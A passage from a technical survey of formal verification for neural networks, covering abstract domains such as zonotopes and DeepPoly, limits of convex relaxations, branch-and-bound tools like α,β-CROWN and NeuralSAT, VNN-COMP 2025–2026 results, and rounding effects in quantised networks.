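in which each noise symbol εⱼ can take any value from −1 to 1. Different neurons share the same symbols, so the verifier can tell that they vary together. An input from 1 to 2, for example, becomes 1.5 + 0.5ε₁. To find a neuron's range, the verifier adds up the sizes of the coefficients aⱼ, and subtracts the total from c or adds it.

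A zonotope is a symmetric shape with flat sides, and it can fit a set of points more closely than a box. In both of their papers, Yang and colleagues enclose the points (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 1) in a box with an area of 4, a zonotope with an area of 3, and the smallest possible polyhedron, which has an area of 2.

Weighted sums turn zonotopes into zonotopes without any error, but ReLUs need an approximation. If the input x ranges from l to u and crosses zero, the output is

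y = λx + μ + με_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The ReLU rule describes a strip between two parallel lines. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the ReLU's graph, and the lower line touches the graph at zero. The new symbol ε_new covers the space between them. The rule comes from the verifier DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018).

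Zonotopes prove Tsao's property, with an output range of about 0.55 to 1.15. Intervals give 0.44 to 1.08, so zonotopes improve the lower bound but worsen the upper one. The strip includes points below zero, so the analysis allows the first ReLU to output values down to −0.17, even though a ReLU's output is never negative. Since either analysis can give the better bound, it is worth running both and taking the better one each time.

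For the example network, let x = ε₁. Both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, which gives λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4. Then

ReLU(x) becomes ½ε₁ + ¼ + ¼ε₂,

ReLU(−x) becomes −½ε₁ + ¼ + ¼ε₃,

d becomes ε₁ − ½ε₁ − ½ε₁ − ¼ε₂ + ¼ε₃ = −¼ε₂ + ¼ε₃.

The input cancels, and only the errors from the two ReLUs remain. They add up to an upper bound of 0.5, which is much tighter than 2 but still above 0.1.

Small approximation errors matter a lot in deep networks, because the analysis of each layer starts from the overestimate of the layer before. Yang and colleagues measured this effect on networks that classify MNIST digits, allowing every pixel above 0.4 to become brighter. The table shows the width of the range each method computed for one output score. Planet, a solver-based verifier that uses linear approximations, had a time limit of one hour per run.

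| Hidden neurons | Boxes | Zonotopes | Boxes with symbolic propagation | Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 42 | 19 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 300 | 94 | 52 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 1,200 | 7,721 | 5,901 | 2,184 | 233 |
| 1,800 | 437,920 | 401,533 | 150,322 | Timed out |
| 12,412 (convolutional) | 990 | 373 | 468 | Timed out |

A score range 150,000 wide is too wide to show which digit has the highest score. On the convolutional network, zonotopes did better than symbolic propagation because they handle max pooling, which takes the largest of several values, more precisely. Combining the two methods reduced the width to 160.

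Yang and colleagues also proved that boxes with symbolic propagation are more precise than plain zonotopes on fully connected networks. However, their proof uses an older zonotope rule that discards the relationships between ReLUs whose ranges cross zero. With DeepZ's rule, zonotopes can be more precise. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, zonotopes give the exact range of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is 0 to 1, while boxes with symbolic propagation give 0 to 2.

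### Linear bounds: DeepPoly and CROWN

General polyhedra would be more precise than zonotopes, but their number of constraints can grow exponentially. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced a compromise called DeepPoly, which Marabou also uses. DeepPoly limits each neuron to one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, plus a numerical range. Another group developed essentially the same domain, called CROWN.

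For a ReLU with input x from l to u, where l < 0 < u, the bounds on the output y are

αx ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The upper bound is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), as in a zonotope. The lower bound can be the line αx for any slope α from 0 to 1, because max(0, x) is never less than αx. DeepPoly uses a slope of either 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The area is ½u(u − l) for slope 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) for slope 1, so it chooses 0 if u is at most −l.

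To find a neuron's range, the verifier substitutes the bounds backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. In the example from the DeepPoly paper, two inputs x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, and the first layer computes p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both ReLUs have inputs from −2 to 2, so the upper bounds are

p ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and q ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1.

Analyzing the next layer requires a bound on p + q. Adding the two inequalities cancels x₂ and leaves p + q ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. Intervals would give a bound of 4, and the true maximum is 2.

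The network's two outputs are ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q) + 1 and ReLU(p − q), and the property to verify is that the first is always greater. Comparing their computed ranges, 1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2, can't prove this because the ranges overlap. But if the verifier subtracts the second output from the first before it computes a range, ReLU(p − q) cancels and leaves ReLU(p + q) + 1. This difference is always at least 1, which proves the property.

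For the example network, the upper bound on d needs a lower bound for ReLU(x), which has a minus sign, and an upper bound for ReLU(−x):

d ≤ x − αx + ½(1 − x) = (½ − α)x + ½.

With a slope of α, the maximum for x between −1 and 1 is ½ + |½ − α|. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a maximum of 1, while the best slope, ½, gives ½. So the slope with the smallest area does not always give the best final bound. A refinement called α-CROWN tunes the bounds by gradient ascent, as Kaulen and colleagues explain. It can stop at any time because every slope between 0 and 1 is valid.

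Even the best slope does not prove that d is below 0.1.

### From AI2 to PyRAT

Gehr and colleagues evaluated AI2 on 20 networks, the largest with 53,000 neurons. A year earlier, Reluplex had verified networks of 300 neurons, though for different kinds of properties. They also used AI2 to test defences against adversarial examples. One attack, FGSM, adds a fixed pattern of noise multiplied by a number ε. At ε = 0.3, it made an undefended network misclassify a 0 as a 9. For a network trained with a defence, AI2 proved that the attack could not succeed on this image at any ε from 0 to 0.3. This result is narrower than robustness because it rules out only one pattern of noise, not every small change.

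DeepZ proved a network with 88,500 hidden neurons robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on 97% of the images tested, taking 133 seconds on average. But it became much less precise when larger changes were allowed, which was one reason for developing DeepPoly. DeepPoly was also the first verifier to prove robustness to rotations that blend neighbouring pixels. The rotated images do not form a box, and a single shape around all of them was too loose, so the researchers divided the range of angles into small pieces and proved robustness for each piece. By 2025, specialised domains could handle networks with more than 100 layers, according to the monograph by Singh, Laurel and colleagues.

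The verification tool PyRAT relies mainly on abstract interpretation. The French research organisation CEA has developed it since 2019, and it came third in the 2025 verification competition. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes how it works.

PyRAT first uses random inputs and adversarial attacks to look for a counterexample to the property. It also rewrites the network to make it easier to analyse. For a property that compares two outputs, it adds a final layer that computes their difference. It replaces max pooling with ReLUs, using max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. An older version of this replacement used three ReLUs instead of one, and each extra ReLU could add error.

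PyRAT analyses the network with several abstract domains at once and intersects the results. It always includes boxes, because they take little compute and rule out negative ReLU outputs. Zonotope analysis gets slower as the network gets deeper, since every ReLU whose input range crosses zero adds a noise symbol. PyRAT can merge symbols to limit their number, which loses some precision but keeps the result sound.

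One of PyRAT's domains, the constrained zonotope, adds the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x to the strip for each ReLU. Finding a neuron's range then becomes an optimisation problem. PyRAT solves the dual problem, in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound, so stopping early gives a looser but still valid bound.

PyRAT rounds each operation in the direction that loosens the bounds, so rounding errors cannot make them too tight. This works only on CPUs, so when PyRAT uses a GPU, as it can for large networks, its guarantee does not cover rounding errors.

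### Limits of convex relaxations

With a constrained zonotope, the region for each ReLU is the triangle defined by y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), which is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. All the shapes in this section are convex.

The triangle still gives only 0.5 for the example network. At x = 0 it allows ReLU(x) to be 0 and ReLU(−x) to be 0.5, so d can be 0.5. The triangle is the smallest convex region around a single ReLU, so no method that approximates the ReLUs separately can improve on this result. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier, after work by Salman and colleagues in 2019. It also applies to intervals, which lose further information in weighted sums.

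In the example, a network with all its weights set to zero would solve the problem, since it computes the same function. But some functions have no such replacement. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. For x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

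A multi-neuron relaxation approximates several ReLUs jointly. In the example network, (x, ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) equals (−1, 0, 1) at x = −1, (0, 0, 0) at x = 0 and (1, 1, 0) at x = 1. All other possible values lie on the line segments joining the first point to the second and the second to the third. The smallest convex region containing them is the triangle with these three points as corners. The equation ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x holds at every corner and, because it is linear, across the whole triangle. So d = x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = 0, which proves the property without splitting into cases.

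Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even the best possible convex relaxation of whole layers cannot give exact bounds for some networks. In one of their examples, the first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every real output of the first layer but 0 at the midpoint. A convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain (1, 1), so the relaxation cannot give a lower bound above 0. Increasing the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

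Relaxing several layers jointly does not remove the limit either. If the method jointly relaxes any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues can construct a network on which it fails. They insert layers that copy their inputs, until no jointly relaxed group spans both halves of the original network. Relaxing all the layers together would give exact bounds, but computing that relaxation is as hard as the original problem. Verifiers can also restore completeness by splitting the problem into cases.

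### Training networks that are easier to verify

The failures above are worst cases, and developers can choose which networks they train. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training data, and the resulting networks often violate safety specifications. Certified training adds the verifier to the training process. For each training image, the verifier computes bounds on the scores over a region of similar images. Training still adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, but the loss now measures how far these bounds are from meeting the specification.

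To see why this can work, suppose the example network multiplies d by a weight w, which starts at 1. The output is 0 whatever w is, but intervals give an upper bound of 2w. Training that penalises this bound would reduce w, and once w is below 0.05, intervals alone are enough to prove that the output is below 0.1.

That improvement has no downside because the function never changes, but in an image classifier, smaller weights can also weaken the responses that distinguish one class from another. The monograph by Singh, Laurel and colleagues describes a conflict between accuracy and safety, with an extreme case in which a classifier is perfectly robust because it gives every image the same label. Training with an imprecise verifier can reduce accuracy significantly, because the network also has to compensate for the verifier's errors. A more precise verifier is not necessarily better, since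 its bounds can be too complicated for training to optimise well. Either kind adds computation to training because the verifier has to run at every step.

The same monograph gives some evidence of what these networks lose, by comparing proofs of robustness for networks trained in different ways. Proofs for ordinary networks relied on input features that made no sense to people. Proofs for networks from certified training did not rely on such features, but they also missed some meaningful ones. Combining certified training with training on adversarial examples kept the meaningful features and filtered out some of those that made no sense.

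Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations. They prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has a ReLU network that computes it and that a multi-neuron relaxation can bound exactly. Single-neuron relaxations can do this only for functions with one input. The theorem does not show that training would find such a network, and they leave practical algorithms to future work.

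### Comparison with solvers

Solvers keep the exact constraints for every neuron, while abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of outputs with a larger one. Reluplex can therefore prove the property of the example network, whereas a single pass with zonotopes or linear bounds gives a bound of 0.5, which is too loose to prove it.

A complete solver usually returns "unknown" because it has run out of time, and a longer run may settle the question. Abstract interpretation can return "unknown" in a fraction of a second, and running it again with the same settings gives the same result. The user has to choose a more precise domain or divide the inputs into smaller regions instead.

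The difference in running time is clearest on larger networks. Yang and colleagues looked for the largest brightness change, up to 0.6, for which each method could prove robustness on one image. On a network with 600 hidden neurons, boxes with symbolic propagation reached 0.4 in 90 seconds, while Planet's bounds reached 0.6 in about 22 minutes. With 1,200 hidden neurons, both methods reached 0.3, but the boxes took about five minutes and Planet took more than four hours. A single pass with boxes, zonotopes or DeepPoly also avoids the exponential worst case of solvers, because it never splits into cases.

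Solvers have an advantage when a property is false, because they return a counterexample. Abstract interpretation usually cannot, so PyRAT searches for counterexamples separately. However, if the whole output shape for some region violates the property, every input in that region is a counterexample, and PyRAT returns one of them.

Adding a new type of layer tends to be easier with abstract interpretation than with a linear constraint solver, because it requires only a sound transformer for that layer. For example, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. PyRAT draws a straight line between the ends of the curve over the input range, finds how far the curve goes above and below the line, and encloses the curve in a strip of that width. A linear constraint solver can handle max pooling by rewriting it with ReLUs, but no finite number of linear cases describes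 a sigmoid exactly, so the solver's developers must either approximate the function or extend the solver. Abstract interpretation still takes expert work. Urban and Miné observe that, compared with older verification methods, it moves the effort from the user to the analysis designer.

Solvers can also use bounds from abstract interpretation, as Marabou does. Yang and colleagues ran Reluplex on 25 robustness queries for an ACAS Xu network, with and without bounds from boxes and symbolic propagation. The bounds took less than a second per query to compute and cut the total time from 9.16 hours to 1.41. On one query the two runs gave opposite answers, so at least one of them was wrong. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, and Yang and colleagues warn that rounding errors can make such solvers unsound.

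## Tools that combine solving and abstraction

α,β-CROWN won the seventh VNN-COMP, held in Lisbon in July 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that it correctly answered 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track queries. It had also won every year from 2021 to 2025, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify*. Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT took the next three places. All four tools compute bounds quickly, as abstract interpretation does, and split the problem into cases, as a solver does, wherever the bounds are too loose. Researchers call this combination branch and bound.

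### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier starts with the whole problem and works as follows:

1. Compute bounds on the network's outputs for the current part of the problem.
2. If the bounds prove the property, close this part.
3. If a search finds an input that breaks the property, stop and return the counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the part in two and treat each half in the same way.

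The verifier proves the property by closing every part. The proof is sound if the bounds are sound, because the parts together cover the whole input region. The method is complete because the verifier can keep splitting until every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, which leaves a linear problem it can solve exactly. Most parts close long before this point. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues point out in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) that most modern verifiers follow this scheme.

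In the example network d(x) = x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), linear bounds alone could not show that d is below 0.1 for x between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range at zero makes both ReLUs linear in each half, and the linear bounds then give exactly 0, which proves the property. Interval bounds can also prove it, but they need 32 pieces. On a range of width w that does not cross zero, they bound d by w, so the verifier has to keep halving until each piece is 1/16 wide. Tool builders constantly face this trade-off, since tighter bounds take longer to compute but leave fewer pieces to check.

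They also have to choose what to split. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 boxes. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each of those would give more than 10⁹⁰⁰ boxes. PyRAT therefore splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones.

PyRAT's results on ACAS Xu show how much splitting adds to abstract interpretation. In 2026, PyRAT, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 186 queries, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The properties in the first 45 queries are all true, and PyRAT proved each in under three seconds.

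### How α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds

α,β-CROWN builds on α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of CROWN's linear bounds. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the team's description of the tool, according to which it tunes the bounds on hidden neurons together with those on the outputs. The hidden bounds matter because they determine how loose the relaxation of each ReLU is.

The β in the name deals with a problem that splitting creates. Suppose the verifier assumes the first ReLU in the example network is active. It can then replace ReLU(x) with x, which leaves d = ReLU(−x), whose linear upper bound is ½(1 − x). But the input box still runs from −1 to 1, and at x = −1 the bound is 1. This is worse than the 0.5 the verifier had before the split, because the calculation ignores that x is at least 0 in this branch.

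The verifier uses that fact by adding βx to an upper bound. If x ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0, then βx is never negative, so the bound stays valid. The input to the second ReLU is −x, which is therefore at most −x + βx. With β = 1 this bound is 0, so the second ReLU is inactive and d = 0. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the tool can tune β along with α.

Cutting planes tighten the relaxation further. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation do not. In the example network, one such inequality is ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) ≤ −x, and adding it immediately gives d ≤ 0. α,β-CROWN has two methods for using cutting planes, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and BICCOS infers them from the search itself. Suppose the search has shown that no counterexample has ReLUs 1 and 2 active and ReLU 3 inactive. If aᵢ is 1 when ReLU i is active and 0 when it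 is inactive, then

a₁ + a₂ − a₃ ≤ 1

excludes exactly this combination. The verifier can use the inequality in every other branch.

In 2025 the team added Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away regions that cannot contain a counterexample. In the example network, a slope of 1 gives d ≤ ½ − ½x, and a slope of 0 gives d ≤ ½ + ½x. A counterexample needs d ≥ 0.1, so its x must lie between −0.8 and 0.8. Recomputing the bounds on this range narrows it to between −0.6 and 0.6. After five rounds only x = 0 is left, where d is 0, so the property is proved without a split.

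The α,β-CROWN team reported that clipping could reduce the number of subproblems and the running time by over 50% on queries about the stability of neural controllers. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a larger reduction in subproblems, from 142 million to 5.3 million (96%), but a smaller one in time, from 115 to 84 seconds (27%). The time fell by less because clipping itself takes time.

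A search with millions of subproblems is practical because bound calculations are mostly matrix operations, which a graphics processor can carry out for many subproblems at once. The simplex method is much harder to speed up in this way. In 2026 the top eight tools all ran on machines with graphics processors, while the three entries that ran on ordinary processors came ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

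For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also use an exact encoding with 0-or-1 variables, like the one used with Gurobi in the Reluplex experiments. It replaces the very large constant M in that encoding with its own bounds on each neuron. If the solver then lets a 0-or-1 variable take any value between 0 and 1, it still gets the triangle relaxation of the ReLU.

### NeuralSAT and learning from conflicts

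Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen's group at George Mason University modeled NeuralSAT on SMT solvers. In an SMT solver such as Z3, a SAT solver makes the true-or-false choices, and a theory solver checks whether those choices are compatible with the arithmetic constraints. In NeuralSAT, each true-or-false variable records whether a ReLU is active, and the theory solver uses an abstraction of the network.

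In NeuralSAT, the SAT solver picks a state for one ReLU, and the abstraction computes new bounds under that assumption. These bounds may determine the states of other ReLUs, which the SAT solver then treats as fixed. If the bounds rule out a counterexample under the current choices, NeuralSAT records the conflict as a clause and goes back to change an earlier choice.

Suppose the solver has assumed that ReLUs 1, 3 and 4 are active and ReLU 2 is inactive, and has found that no counterexample is possible. It could record that these four choices never occur together in a counterexample. But if the contradiction depended only on ReLUs 2 and 4, it can record a stronger clause:

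ReLU 2 is active or ReLU 4 is inactive.

The first clause excludes one sixteenth of all combinations of ReLU states, and the second excludes a quarter. The second applies whatever the states of ReLUs 1 and 3. Whenever the solver later assumes that ReLU 4 is active, it can infer that ReLU 2 is active too, without computing any bounds. Reluplex already used conflicts to decide how many splits to undo. Clause learning also stores the reason for each conflict, so the solver does not have to derive it again in other branches.

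A BICCOS cutting plane contains the same kind of information in a different form. The inequality a₁ + a₂ − a₃ ≤ 1 and the clause "ReLU 1 is inactive, or ReLU 2 is inactive, or ReLU 3 is active" exclude the same combination of ReLU states. A SAT solver uses the clause to derive further true-or-false facts, while α,β-CROWN uses the inequality to tighten numerical bounds.

Short clauses exclude more, so it helps to find which splits a contradiction depends on. Isac and colleagues describe how PICID does this. When its arithmetic solver finds that a branch has no solution, the solver also produces multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a single impossible one. PICID ignores the constraints that this combination does not use, traces the others back to the splits that led to them, and includes only those splits in the clause. Some earlier tools looked for short clauses by running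 a linear solver repeatedly, which takes additional time.

Elsaleh and colleagues measured the benefit of keeping a verifier's clauses between queries. Many tasks involve a series of similar queries. For instance, to find the largest distance at which a classifier is robust around an image, a program tries one distance and then a larger or smaller one, depending on the answer. A clause from a query with a distance of 0.1 also holds for 0.05, because the larger region contains the smaller one. It may fail for 0.2, so the verifier reuses clauses only from queries with larger distances.

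In a test on 1,000 MNIST images, adding clause reuse to Marabou cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds per image and increased the number of images with an answer from 160 to 185. On 491 queries from training a stability certificate for a spacecraft docking system, it cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. Reused clauses had an effect only about eight times per image in the first experiment and twice per query in the second, but a single use can remove a large part of the search.

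A third experiment, on explaining a traffic-sign classifier's decisions, showed much less benefit. Only 70 of the 1,000 inputs produced conflicts that the verifier could reuse. For those 70, the explanations shrank from an average of 849 input features to 844, although the verifier reached small explanations sooner. Clause reuse evidently depends on queries that are closely related and hard enough to cause conflicts.

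### Rules and results of the competition

VNN-COMP gives every tool the same networks and specifications in standard formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for specifications. The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Each team can choose a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, or one with fewer cores and a graphics processor. Each query has a fixed time limit, and since 2025 tools have received no bonus for speed.

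A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The ranking totals these points separately for each benchmark, a set of related queries. The tool with the highest total on a benchmark receives a score of 100, and the others receive scores in proportion, or 0 if their total is negative. The final score is the sum of these scores over all benchmarks, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. Benchmarks go into the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for them, and into the extended track otherwise.

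The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks, for a maximum score of 2,400. Eleven teams entered 13 tools.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
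| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN had the best score, or shared it, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. It also received the full 600 points on the six benchmarks of the extended track.

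Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It combines several known techniques, including zonotopes, tuned slopes and an exact solver, with its own branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor. It came within 3% of the winner's score and gave no wrong answers.

NeuralSAT made 94 errors, 86 on a benchmark of text classifiers and eight on one designed to test verifiers, and it scored 0 on both. If it had returned "unknown" for these 94 queries, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third, ahead of PyRAT. Agate's 955 errors were due at least in part to a last-minute bug, found by its developer, that had produced invalid counterexamples.

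The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew, leaving seven in the ranking. Kaulen and colleagues counted errors twice, first accepting only counterexamples that exactly violated the specification, then also those that missed by up to 0.000001.

| Tool | Score | Queries decided | Errors, exact check | Errors, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
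| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

The scores and the numbers of queries decided come from the exact check. With the tolerance, α,β-CROWN reached the maximum of 1,600, and nnenum moved ahead of NNV.

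The organisers introduced the second count because rounding differences made some counterexamples break a property on one machine but not on another. However, a tolerance can make a true property count as false. If a network's largest output is 0.0999999, the output stays below 0.1, but a check with a tolerance of 0.000001 would still accept a "counterexample", so both "true" and "false" could count as correct answers.

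Under the organisers' compromise for 2026, the input of a counterexample must meet the specification exactly. If the output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample does not count as evidence against another tool's "proved" result.

### What the scores say about the two traditions

SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered in 2026 as a baseline, is the closest thing to a test of how much case splitting helps. It searches for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property using linear bounds with tuned slopes, but it never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Part of the gap may be due to SuperSimple running without a graphics processor.

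The gap also varied widely between benchmarks. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting made almost no difference. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple proved 54 and α,β-CROWN proved 139.

The rankings contain no comparable test of a solver without abstraction. Marabou is in neither the 2025 nor the 2026 ranking, and it now uses abstract bounds anyway. NeuralSAT has the most solver-like design of the leading tools, but it differs from α,β-CROWN in too many other ways for their scores to show whether clause learning helps. Controlled comparisons, such as those by Elsaleh and colleagues, are better evidence.

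The choice of benchmarks also affects the ranking. The α,β-CROWN team proposed, alone or with others, at least seven of the 25 benchmarks used in 2025. For some of these, it removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. This made the benchmarks harder, but it also made CROWN's limits the basis for choosing the images. One of the seven, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a neural controller. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 of its queries, and no other tool solved more than nine.

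Teams can also tune their tools for each benchmark, so a newcomer using default settings may get much worse results. NeuralSAT's developers say it runs without such tuning. The organisers have listed less tuning and stricter soundness checks as goals for future competitions.

Soundness is the hardest property to judge from the scores, because a wrong "proved" is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples a network's outputs to look for the extremes, and returns "proved" if the extremes it finds stay within the specification. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, yet SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks in 2026, the same score as tools that had proved the properties. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

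ACT's result on a benchmark of small image transformers is difficult to interpret for the same reason. ACT returned "proved" for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or it may have made undetected mistakes. It gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. ACT's 200 answers reduced α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5.

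### Why some tiny networks are hard

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size was a poor predictor of how hard they were to verify. The largest was VGG16, an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The LSNC-ReLU network has only 275 parameters and six inputs, yet most tools could not prove any of its properties.

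A larger network makes each bound calculation slower, but the number of calculations depends on how many ReLUs are unstable. A ReLU is unstable if its input range crosses zero, and only unstable ReLUs need splitting. Some of the VGG16 specifications allow only a single pixel to change, so most ReLUs stay in the same state. The LSNC-ReLU specifications cover a ring-shaped region of the controller's possible states, where the inputs vary far more.

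A verifier can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs only when the specification allows few inputs to vary. Checking a single-pixel change can therefore be easy even if the image is huge.

A benchmark called Relusplitter isolates the effect of unstable ReLUs. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen take a network and a property and build a second network that computes the same function but has more unstable ReLUs. The identity behind the example network shows how this is possible. If a ReLU's input z lies between 1 and 3, the ReLU is always active and returns z. The expression

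2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. The function and the property stay the same while the verifier's job gets harder. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries in this benchmark, which include some of the original networks, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52.

Training also has a large effect on how often verification times out. Kaulen used certified training to produce image classifiers and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 robustness queries per network. Two of the networks had the same wide architecture and training images, but Kaulen trained and tested one for pixel changes of up to 2/255 and the other for changes of up to 8/255. α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3% of the queries for the first network and only 1.3% for the second, even though the second network's queries allowed larger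 changes. However, the second network classified only 58% of unchanged test images correctly, compared with 85% for the first. Training for larger changes probably led it to learn a simpler function that is easier to bound.

For the 2026 competition, Kaulen chose 60 of the queries on six such networks, including some that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved any property. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, and the other nine were unresolved. These networks have at most 1.8 million parameters, but most of their weights are either −1 or 1, and they use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Linear bounds approximate this jump poorly.

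## Integer and binary networks checked bit by bit

Developers usually train networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, but many mobile and embedded devices run them with integers of far fewer bits. Converting a network's weights and neuron values to such integers, called quantisation, saves memory and energy. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) cites the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, which mainly runs 8-bit networks.

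A quantised network treats each integer as a multiple of a fixed step. With F fractional bits the step is 2⁻ᶠ, so with two fractional bits the integer 3 stands for 0.75. The network rounds its intermediate results to multiples of the step, and verifiers for real-number networks ignore this rounding.

### When a proof does not carry over

Rounding can break a property that holds over the real numbers. Consider a version of the example network whose hidden neurons halve their inputs:

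d(x) = x − 2 ReLU(x/2) + 2 ReLU(−x/2).

Over the real numbers, the output is still 0 for every x. Now suppose the network uses two fractional bits and its hidden neurons round down. The input 0.25 becomes the integer 1. Half of 1 rounds down to 0, and half of −1 rounds down to −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Both hidden neurons output 0, so the network outputs 0.25 and d is no longer below 0.1. For any number of fractional bits, the largest output is one step, so the property fails with three fractional bits or fewer and holds with four or more.

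Adding bits does not always make a quantized network more robust. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) gives a seven-neuron network that is robust around a certain input with one or three fractional bits, but not with two. Rounding errors can change direction as precision increases. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three.

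The rounding rule matters too. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give the example

ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂),

which should be at least 2.7 at x₁ = 0.749 and x₂ = 0.498. Over the real numbers it is 2.745. With six fractional bits, rounding the inputs down gives 172/64 = 2.6875, which breaks the property. (The paper prints 2.6867.) Rounding them to the nearest step instead gives 2.75, which satisfies it.

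### One neuron in bits

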